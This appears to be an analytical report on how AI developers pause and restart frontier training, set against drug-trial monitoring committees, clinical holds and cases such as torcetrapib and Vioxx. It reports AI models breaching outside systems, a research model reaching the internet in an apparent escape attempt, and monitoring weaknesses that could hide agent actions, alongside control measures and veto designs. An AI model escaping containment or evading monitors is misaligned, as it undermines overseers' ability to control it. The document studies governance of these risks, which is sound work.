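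The incident is mixed evidence about the August restart. The stronger barriers OpenAI had been building did not keep the model offline. But Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers heard about it three minutes later. That was within the 30-minute target OpenAI had set in August. The company considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

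OpenAI also permanently abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more training against this kind of behaviour. The original run had already penalised attempts to get out, and the model had made one anyway. Repairing the network would have removed this way out, but resuming from the old checkpoint would have brought back a model likely to try others.

OpenAI said publicly that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). During the pause, the company cut off internet access for training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed on 1 October. These steps are sensible, but no one outside OpenAI can use "confident" as a test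 for restarting.

Outsiders also had little chance to object. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, five days after the incident, and disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using. Reuters reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

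In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a more permanent arrangement. Training takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research work, the company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That figure doesn't include the time it takes to notice the problem.

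### Anthropic's delay

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's position in August was that its safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. That position was hard to sustain because Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had got into real outside systems. In late September, Beijing Business Today reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, frozen the settings of some RL environments and paused non-essential training.

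At the end of November, Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It continued research at a smaller scale. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a general pause in AI development. He calls it infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. But he thinks developers have reached a dangerous period and should slow down enough to get through it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

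It makes sense to wait before pretraining because Anthropic can then have improved safeguards in place from the first day of the run. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, but without a published standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether a start on schedule meant that the safety work had succeeded or only that the six weeks had run out.

### The halts compared

| | Vaccine trials, 2020 | OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, from November 2026 |
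|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious illness in one participant | Breach of another company's systems, and signs that Astra might be Critical | A research model's limited internet access | No incident, but a wish to improve security and alignment |
| What stopped | Vaccinations worldwide | RL on models meant for release, the largest planned run, much of the Astra work | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
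| What continued | Review of the safety data | Smaller runs, and work that met the new security rules | ChatGPT and the public API | Smaller-scale research |
| Was there a written criterion? | Yes, an unexplained serious illness leads to a pause and review | For Astra, but not for the rest | For pausing suspicious activity, but not for so wide a halt | None that covers this delay |
| Who decided to halt | AstraZeneca | OpenAI, which named no individual | OpenAI, which named no individual | Anthropic |
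| What the restart required | Agreement from each country's regulator | Stricter security for Astra, "more evidence" for the largest run | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| Could outsiders check? | Regulators and safety committees could, the public could not | No outside approval needed | No outside approval needed | No outside approval needed, though evaluators working inside the company may see some of the evidence |

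In all four cases, the company itself decided to stop. The vaccine trials differ from the AI cases mainly in how they restarted, because AstraZeneca could not decide on its own that the problem was over.

### Incidents, gates and improvisation

A company that halts work after an incident can at best prevent the next one. If it agrees beforehand to stop at a planned gate and look at the evidence, whether or not anything has happened, it can also prevent the first accident.

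OpenAI's September pause was a response to an incident, but its August measures were only partly so. The breach led to the first restrictions, and a capability threshold set in 2025 led to the restrictions on Astra. The hold on the largest run works like a gate, because the run cannot begin until someone has reviewed evidence from smaller runs. However, OpenAI added this hold only after the breach.

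Anthropic's delay fits neither description well. It came where a gate before pretraining would be, but no published rule required it. It would become a real gate if the company wrote down what has to be true in January and was prepared to wait longer if those conditions weren't met.

OpenAI came closer to an ordinary gate when it held back the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, during its September pause. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Holding back a model that fails a review is how a gate should work, though OpenAI hadn't published the standard it applied. But a release decision comes too late to prevent the kind of accident that had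 just halted training.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has criticised such pauses as ad hoc. He is largely right about the AI cases, but a pause is not ad hoc just because an incident prompted it. The vaccine pause also responded to an incident, and nobody had predicted that particular illness. AstraZeneca did not have to improvise because everyone already knew that an unexplained serious illness meant a halt, who would review the data, and whose permission the company needed to continue.

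AI companies could reply that their incidents are new and that a hurried pause is better than none. Nobody can list every possible failure in advance, which explains why a trigger might be vague, as the grounds for a clinical hold are. But it doesn't explain why the companies have no procedure for restarting, especially OpenAI, which said in September that it expected to pause again.

OpenAI took a step towards such a procedure on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration because AI is harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. A firm rule of this kind would make every restart a go or stop decision. OpenAI resumed training three days later, and Reuters' account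 of the restart mentions repairs and tests but no safety case.

### What a restart could require

A developer could copy most of the clinical hold's procedure without waiting for a regulator. Whoever orders a halt would list the problems in writing within a few days. The training team would answer each point with evidence, and someone outside the team would reply by a fixed date. If no reply came, the run would stay stopped. This would have required little extra work from OpenAI in September, since it was already finding and fixing flaws, but would have left a record that an outside evaluator could examine.

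The evidence should cover more than the original fault, because fixing one flaw in a training environment does little to show how many others there are. Two teams can estimate that number by searching separately. Suppose the first team finds ten flaws and the second finds eight, including four that the first team also found. The second team found four of the first team's ten, so it probably finds about 40% of all the flaws. If its eight are 40% of the total, the total is about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain to be found.

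The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Teams of AI agents built on the same model are especially likely to miss the same flaws, so a developer would do better to use different models, or people, for the second search. It could then write a condition such as "restart when the estimated number of remaining serious flaws is below one", and keep a margin for flaws that both teams would miss.

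The developer also needs evidence about the model's behaviour. Suppose one run in 2,000 led to an escape attempt before the halt, and the developer wants to show that further training has cut the rate to one in 20,000. Testers would need about 60,000 runs without an attempt to be 95% confident that the rate is below that level. An AI developer can copy a checkpoint and run thousands of tests at once, while vaccine developers could not repeat a trial on that scale during a pause. The test runs have to resemble real training closely, because a model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them.

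## Who can say stop

Conditions for stopping or restarting a project do little good if the people who apply them want it to go ahead. In a large drug trial, different bodies hold the powers to see the results, advise what to do about them, block the work, and permit it to restart. At an AI developer, a few executives usually hold all four powers.

### How drug trials divide the powers

| | Sees results by treatment group during the trial | Advises | Can block | Can permit a restart |
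|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | Yes | Yes, the sponsor | No | No |
| Sponsor | Normally not | No | Yes | Yes, unless another body has also stopped the trial |
| Ethics board | Normally not, but sees reports of serious side effects | Can ask for changes | Yes, at the hospitals it covers | Yes, after its own suspension |
| Regulator | Can ask for them | Yes | Yes, through a clinical hold | Yes, after its own hold |

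An ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board, protects the patients at one hospital or a group of hospitals. US rules require at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. The board must approve a trial before it begins and review it at least once a year. It can suspend the trial if patients suffer unexpected serious harm.

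The data monitoring committee (DMC) has the most information but the least authority. Before the trial begins, the committee and the sponsor agree on a *charter* that names the members, usually at least three, including a statistician and doctors who know the disease. The charter also sets out how often they meet, which results they receive, the boundaries for stopping, how they vote and who gets their advice.

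Sponsors usually choose and pay the members, so the committee is not fully independent. Members should not work for the company, own its shares or treat patients in the trial, and they have to declare any other links.

A statistician with no other role in the trial prepares the results for each treatment group. The sponsor's staff can attend the open part of a meeting, which covers matters such as enrolment and missing data. Only the committee and the statistician attend the closed part, where they compare the groups. Afterwards the committee normally tells the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, without revealing the figures.

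In 2015 the drug company Orexigen showed why sponsors should not have those figures. It was testing the effect of its weight-loss drug Contrave on heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in about 8,900 people. A quarter of the way through, these events were 41% less common on the drug than on placebo. Orexigen made the result public in a patent filing while the trial was still running. By the halfway point the difference had shrunk to 12%, which could easily have been due to chance. The trial ended early because the disclosure had compromised it.

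US law requires a data monitoring committee (DMC) only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot consent. In other trials, sponsors set one up because regulators expect it or by their own choice. Sponsors also have a strong legal reason to take a DMC's warnings seriously, because a sponsor that concludes its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must end the trials within five working days.

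### Torcetrapib

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL, often called good cholesterol, and hoped it would prevent heart attacks. The main trial included 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half took atorvastatin alone.

By the end of November 2006, 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. If torcetrapib had no effect on survival, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur in about 0.7% of trials. The monitoring committee advised Pfizer to stop, and on 2 December Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug.

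Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib. Two days earlier its chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, had told investors that the drug could be one of the most important of its generation. When the stock market reopened on Monday, Pfizer's shares lost about a tenth of their value, or more than $20 billion.

In the final count, 93 patients died on torcetrapib and 59 died without it, or about one extra death for every 220 patients treated. Torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, by 25%. An executive who saw only the cholesterol measurements would have thought the drug was a success.

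Pfizer's managers were not supposed to see deaths by treatment group, so they never had to decide whether a small early gap between the groups mattered. People who had spent years on the drug might have explained the gap away. The committee members had much less reason to do so, and they reviewed the figures on a schedule that Pfizer's sales plans did not affect.

Pfizer's decision was easier than most, however, because deaths are hard to misread and a company that continued after such advice would have faced regulators and lawsuits. So its quick response is weak evidence of what sponsors do when a committee's warning is less clear.

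A committee that cannot block a company can still put pressure on it by sharing its concerns with others. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in the American trial. The trial's monitoring committee, which the US government had set up, warned the company and government officials in a letter that the figure might rely on outdated data. The government published the concern within about a day, and AstraZeneca released a revised figure of 76% later that week.

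### OpenAI's vetoes and dissent reports

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 divide some of these powers among its staff. Before the company starts or continues a frontier RL run, the training team should write a safety case. The safety case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors what it does, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

Another staff member then looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk separately, and sets out both in a *dissent report*. The training team has to respond. The safety case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can *veto* the run.

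Once training begins, the guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert about it by a set deadline. They say OpenAI should have a plan for immediately pausing every run that depends on a safety case if someone finds a problem that could invalidate that case, such as a new security flaw.

Under OpenAI's older framework, the company's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Under the new guidelines, an objection from the head of safety would be enough to stop a run. But OpenAI called the new guidelines initial and expected them to change. According to Axios, it had also told reporters in August that it was rewriting the older framework. It is therefore unclear how the two will fit together.

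#### Who holds the vetoes

All three veto holders work for OpenAI, which can promote or dismiss them. The head of research or vice-president responsible for a run is also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). That gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but they probably also want the run to succeed more than anyone else reviewing it does.

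Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, has the clearest duty to object. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its separate team for catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI denies this, and told the website TNW that its research leaders for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. In both accounts, senior staff oversee different risks, so Jain's veto depends heavily on what they tell Jain.

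The closest thing to an independent body is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. OpenAI made it an independent board committee in 2024, with authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel with authority to halt the release of new systems.

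Neither the 2026 guidelines nor the OpenAI Foundation's description explicitly gives the committee the power to stop a training run. The guidelines let the committee see the safety cases and require that auditors get enough access to check them. The Foundation says the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, which might be broad enough for the committee to object during training.

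Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government's AI testing centre, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). That background should help him judge a technical safety case, and he is more independent than a current executive. He is only a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the company after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, a financial link that a DMC would try to avoid.

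#### Whether staff can safely object

A dissent report is useful only if its author can be frank and someone with authority listens. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives ignored them, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times. If the executives had been required to reply in writing, there would at least be a record of why they disagreed.

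Later in 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny leaking to the press and believe they followed the company's norms for working with outside groups. This is only their side. Even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, the staff who write dissent reports need to know which conduct could get them dismissed.

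Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a government-run project would allow a stronger form of dissent. A worried employee could raise a concern anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve it, not just record it. Anonymous employees are harder to question, but the representative could relay questions and answers. Technical staff could also trigger an emergency pause themselves.

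If the people who notice a danger cannot stop it, they also need a fast way to warn someone who can. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system that gives urgent intelligence warnings priority over other messages. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time needed to get critical intelligence to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

### What a veto achieves

If any one reviewer can stop a run, the company will stop more dangerous runs but also more safe ones. Suppose three reviewers judge each run independently, and each misses 30% of dangerous runs and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones.

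Under a single-veto rule, a dangerous run goes ahead only if all three reviewers miss the danger, which has a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, chance of happening. The rule also stops a safe run if any reviewer objects, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 27%.

With a majority rule, a dangerous run goes ahead if at least two reviewers miss the danger. The chance that exactly two miss it is 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 18.9%, and the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%, for a total of 21.6%. The same method gives a 2.8% chance of wrongly stopping a safe run.

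| Rule | Dangerous runs missed | Safe runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three can veto | 2.7% | 27% |
| Two of three must object | 22% | 3% |
| All three must object | 66% | 0.1% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous runs are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 20 runs in 1,000 are dangerous, a single-veto rule catches about four more of them than a majority rule, but it also stops about 238 more safe runs. The single-veto rule is better if missing a dangerous run is more than about 63 times as bad as stopping a safe one.

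#### When the reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers who all read the same safety case are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose the safety case contains no sign of the danger in 20% of dangerous runs, perhaps because nobody ran the right test. All three reviewers miss those runs. If each independently misses 12.5% of the remaining dangerous runs, each still misses 30% overall.

The single-veto rule now misses about 20% of dangerous runs instead of 2.7%. More reviewers would barely help, because they would read the same incomplete document.

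Shared incentives can have a similar effect. Suppose all three reviewers worry that a veto will damage their careers, so each fails to object to 60% of dangerous runs and objects to only 3% of safe ones. The single-veto rule then lets through 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, of dangerous runs, the same share that three candid reviewers would let through by majority vote.

One reviewer's incentives can also matter. If the head of research never vetoes a run and the other two reviewers behave as in the original example, OpenAI would miss 9% of dangerous runs and wrongly stop 19% of safe ones. That is still much better than leaving the decision to one person.

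In a drug trial, the people who can raise an alarm have different employers and see different evidence. The data monitoring committee (DMC) examines the results directly instead of relying on the sponsor's summary. An AI developer could imitate this by having one reviewer read the safety case, another test the checkpoint and a third examine the monitoring records. OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do in training, testing and internal use, which would make this easier. The reviewers should also write down their views before discussing them, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others.

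### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also leave most decisions to their own executives, but Anthropic has an unusual body above its management.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, with internal councils approving the response when a model reaches an alert threshold |
| Who can overrule them | The board | More senior Google and Alphabet management |
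| Who chooses the overseers | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board | Google and Alphabet |
| Does anyone without a financial stake have a say? | Yes, the trustees, but mostly indirectly | No outside body has a formal role in the decision |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five, and the trustees choose their successors. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026.

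The trust's main power is to elect directors, who can then replace the chief executive. This could change how the company behaves over several years, but it is too slow to stop a training run on the day it goes wrong. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trustees are less secure than their financial independence from the company might suggest.

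The trust has a more direct say when Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. GovAI reports that the February 2026 policy then requires approval from both the board and the trust, which gives each something close to a veto. But Anthropic's executives normally prepare the analysis that determines whether this rule applies. If they conclude that the overall risk is low enough, they don't need the trust's approval.

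Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is less specific. It says that when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council will review and approve the response plan. It doesn't specify which council must approve the plan or whether one can block what another accepts. All three are internal, and Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, headed the AGI Safety Council in 2025. Legg has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for many years, so he might well be a demanding reviewer, but the structure doesn't ensure that.

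Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. It would like governments to create such a system, and independent bodies to do the work voluntarily until then. The company lets outside experts review and criticise some of its risk reports, but its own executives decide what to do.

### Evaluators inside the company

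Outside evaluators can find problems that a company's own reviewers miss or prefer not to mention. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had this access. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

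Like a DMC, these evaluators see confidential evidence but have no authority to block anything. They can speak more freely, because a DMC normally keeps its findings confidential during a trial. A critical public report could embarrass a company or prompt a regulator to act, much as the government's announcement put pressure on AstraZeneca in 2021. But reports take time, so they are more likely to change a company's habits than to stop a particular training run.

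Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison overstates METR's power. Bank supervisors work for agencies that can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, whereas METR can only criticise Anthropic.

OpenAI announced a similar programme in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, were to spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

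Less than a month later, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said talks were continuing. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the agreement.

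The dispute exposes a weakness in any voluntary arrangement. A company that controls what evaluators see can limit what they find without editing their reports. A DMC's charter addresses this by specifying in advance what data the committee will see. AI evaluators could ask for a similar agreement that lists the checkpoints, training records and staff they may consult, and allows them to disclose publicly when the company refuses a request.

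OpenAI's governance framework doesn't guarantee outside involvement either. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek advice from external experts, including on whether its safeguards are good enough. For EU purposes, the framework gives oversight of serious risks to the board of OpenAI Ireland, another company in the same group.

### What governments can block

Governments can make a company obey, but they have less access to a training run than the company's own staff do. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

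These powers are strongest once a model is on the European market. The act exempts research, testing and development before that point, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over incidents during training. However, companies that sign the EU's code of practice are expected to assess and reduce risks throughout development. The Commission might therefore be able to require better safeguards during training, but it has no clear equivalent of the FDA's power to suspend a trial.

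The United States has no general licensing law for AI models, but its government has still removed models from use. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not require a licence. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

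The withdrawal shows that a government can act quickly without a law written for the purpose. But export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals, not to judge whether a model is safe. Unlike a clinical hold, they set no fixed timetable for the government to explain its objection and answer the company's response. Anthropic had already trained and launched the models, so withdrawing them could not prevent harm during training.

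The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, might reach further. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government could perhaps use it to take control of so much computing power that private companies could no longer train frontier models. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without the approval of Congress or the courts. It would also be a crude way to stop one dangerous training run, because it would stop the safe ones too.

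Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, Congress would give the board of a single government project legal authority to refuse a training run. The plan would have to change considerably to cover several competing companies. A regulator for private developers would need its own technical staff and direct access to test results. Otherwise it would depend on the company's account of the danger, like an internal reviewer who sees only the safety case.

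## How commercial pressure distorts gate decisions

An executive who can veto a training run is usually also responsible for the company's revenue, and often owns its shares. Drug executives are in much the same position. These financial interests can affect a gate decision even if nobody breaks a rule.

Suppose a developer has agreed to halt a run if its model can complete half of 200 hacking tasks. Three weeks before the planned launch, a first round of tests gives a score of 48%, with a margin of error of seven points either way. A fuller round would take a month. Managers who want to launch on time could get past the gate in at least five ways, though each step might also have a good reason behind it:

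| Route | What the managers do | Possible good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evidence | Cite another test, on which the model scored 40% | The other test is more realistic |
| Moving the threshold | Raise the limit to 60% | Defences against hacking have improved |
| Shortening the test | Skip the fuller round | Automated tests give the same answer sooner |
| Reading doubt as permission | Argue that 48% doesn't prove the model is over the limit | The result really is uncertain |
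| Replacing the decision-maker | Pass the decision to an executive who favours the launch | The first reviewer lacks the right expertise |

An outsider can rarely tell from a single decision whether commercial pressure distorted it. Patterns across many decisions are more informative, and drug companies leave enough public records for economists to look for such patterns.

### Companies with little else to sell

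In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Guedj and Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing in people between 1990 and 2002. Mature companies owned 139 of them. The other 96 belonged to early-stage companies, which had annual revenue below $30 million and typically no product on the market.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage companies | Early-stage companies with at least $30 million in cash |
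|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Phase II drugs that went on to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

Guedj and Scharfstein explain the pattern with a simple model. A Phase II trial costs *I*, the drug is worth *X* if it succeeds, and the chance of success is *p*. If the company could sell the drug today for *A*, it should run the trial only if *pX* − *I* is at least *A*. But the manager also gains *b* from continuing the project, perhaps because his job depends on it, so he runs the trial if *pX* − *I* + *b* is at least *A*.

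Suppose a trial costs 20, success is worth 100, and the company could instead sell the drug now for 2. The company should then run the trial only if the chance of success is at least 22%. A manager who places an extra value of 10 on continuing, whether or not the trial succeeds, would run it at 12%. In a mature company, the person deciding can usually choose among several drugs and has less to lose from dropping any one of them.

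The researchers found little sign that small companies were instead taking bigger risks for bigger rewards. The small companies' drugs were about as novel as the others, and the few that reached the market sold less, averaging $12.7 million in first-year sales compared with $99.7 million. However, only seven drugs from early-stage companies reached the market.

The figures also suggest that lax gates were only part of the problem. Of every 100 drugs, about 16 from mature companies reached Phase III within these time limits, compared with eight from early-stage companies. If the early-stage companies had started with equally good drugs and let more of them through, they should have had at least as many in Phase III. They probably started with weaker drugs or couldn't pay for the next step. Even $30 million would not have covered an average Phase III trial, which cost about $86 million at the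 time.

The closest AI equivalent is a developer that depends on its next model for most of its income. Google has other large businesses, but nobody has tested whether having them makes it more willing to stop a training run.

### How companies respond to their rivals

Competition can make companies more cautious. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed Phase II projects from 1997 to 2014 to see what companies did after a rival abandoned a drug. If the rival's drug treated the same disease in the same way, companies more than doubled the rate at which they ended their own projects. If it worked in the same way but treated a different disease, the rate rose by 18%.

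A company might also continue a project after a rival's fails, because it has one fewer competitor. Krieger found this only in markets with little competition, when the failed drug treated the same disease in a different way. On average, companies responded more to the scientific warning in a rival's failure than to the reduced competition, although they responded less to either when their own projects were in the last stage of trials.

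Drug companies can learn from each other's failures because those failures usually become public. If AI developers announced which training runs they had abandoned and why, other companies using the same method might check their own models.

Companies seem to have ignored the warnings in Alzheimer's research. Eleven of the 12 largest trials that Guth examined targeted amyloid, and companies kept targeting it after rivals' drugs had failed. Guth partly blames pressure from shareholders. But drugs based on other theories failed too, so it isn't clear that companies under less pressure would have done better. Guth also infers the pressure from the trial record, not from accounts of the meetings where executives made the decisions.

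Commercial interests can also lead a company to stop a good project. Questcor sold Acthar, a drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions, and had no competitor in the United States. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic alternative, and did not develop it.

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looked for similar cases among more than 16,000 drug projects. A purchase counted as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug that worked in the same way for the same kind of condition. Development was 23.4% less likely to continue after an overlapping purchase than after other purchases. The drop was concentrated in markets with few competitors and among buyers whose own patents had years left. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the price at which companies had to notify the antitrust authorities.

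The researchers estimate that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were meant to remove a future competitor. They had to infer the motive, but they tested several innocent explanations. The pattern held when the acquired company had only one drug, so it was not explained by buyers keeping the best of several. The projects also had not been slowing down before the purchase.

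A large AI developer could similarly buy a small rival, cancel its model and cite safety as the reason. This is only a possibility, but it means that a decision to stop also needs recorded evidence.

### Vioxx

Merck launched the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. It was meant to relieve arthritis while causing fewer ulcers and bleeds than older painkillers. To show this, Merck ran the VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis (*Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*).

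In a trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen, Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach and gut problems. However, 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The researchers who ran the trial favoured the naproxen explanation.

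Naproxen alone could explain the gap only if it prevented about three-quarters of heart attacks. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* cites a pooled analysis of observational studies that suggests a reduction of about 14%, and some of those studies found no clear protection. Chance could have widened the gap, because the trial recorded only about 20 heart attacks. The naproxen explanation was therefore not absurd, but Merck kept selling the drug without first running a trial to settle the question. The cardiologist Eric Topol argued in *Failing the Public Health* that a suitable trial would have cost a fraction of what Merck spent on advertising to the public.

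The published paper also left out three heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. Merck said they happened after a cut-off date set in advance, but the trial counted stomach problems for another month after that.

A clearer example of choosing the evidence comes from two trials of whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used documents from lawsuits to compare Merck's internal count of deaths with the one it sent to the FDA three months later. The last column gives the approximate chance of a gap at least that large, in either direction, if Vioxx had no effect on survival:

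| Merck's count in 2001 | Deaths on Vioxx | Deaths on placebo | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal analysis, April | 34 of 1,069 | 12 of 1,078 | 0.2% |
| Report to the FDA, July | 29 of 1,067 | 17 of 1,075 | 10% |

The internal analysis followed patients after they stopped taking the drug, as the plan for these trials required. In the larger trial, the report to the FDA counted deaths only up to 14 days after a patient stopped treatment. That cutoff can hide harm, because people who stop a drug when they feel ill may die weeks later.

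In December 2001 the FDA asked whether the trial's safety monitoring board knew about the deaths. Merck replied that the larger trial, which was still running, had no such board, and that the differences were probably due to chance. The trial continued for almost two more years, during which 20 more patients died on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. Chance alone could easily explain that later gap, but Psaty and Kronmal think an independent board would have stopped the trial before then.

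Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after another trial found serious blood-clot events, such as heart attacks, in 46 patients on the drug and 26 on placebo. By then more than 80 million people had taken it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* suggests the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. This figure is probably much too high, because it applies the excess risk from a long trial to everyone who took the drug, including people who used it briefly.

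The dates and death counts are well documented, but Merck's motive is disputed. Topol concluded that the company cared more about sales than the danger to patients' hearts. *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (Heinley, 2006), written for Merck, called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false". Kronmal had worked for a plaintiff's lawyer, so neither side was neutral. Harlan Krumholz, a cardiologist who testified for patients, read many of the company's emails and thought its staff sincerely believed in the drug. Sincere belief and financial interest can lead to the same choices, and in either case an independent committee with the full death counts would have helped.

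### What is documented in AI

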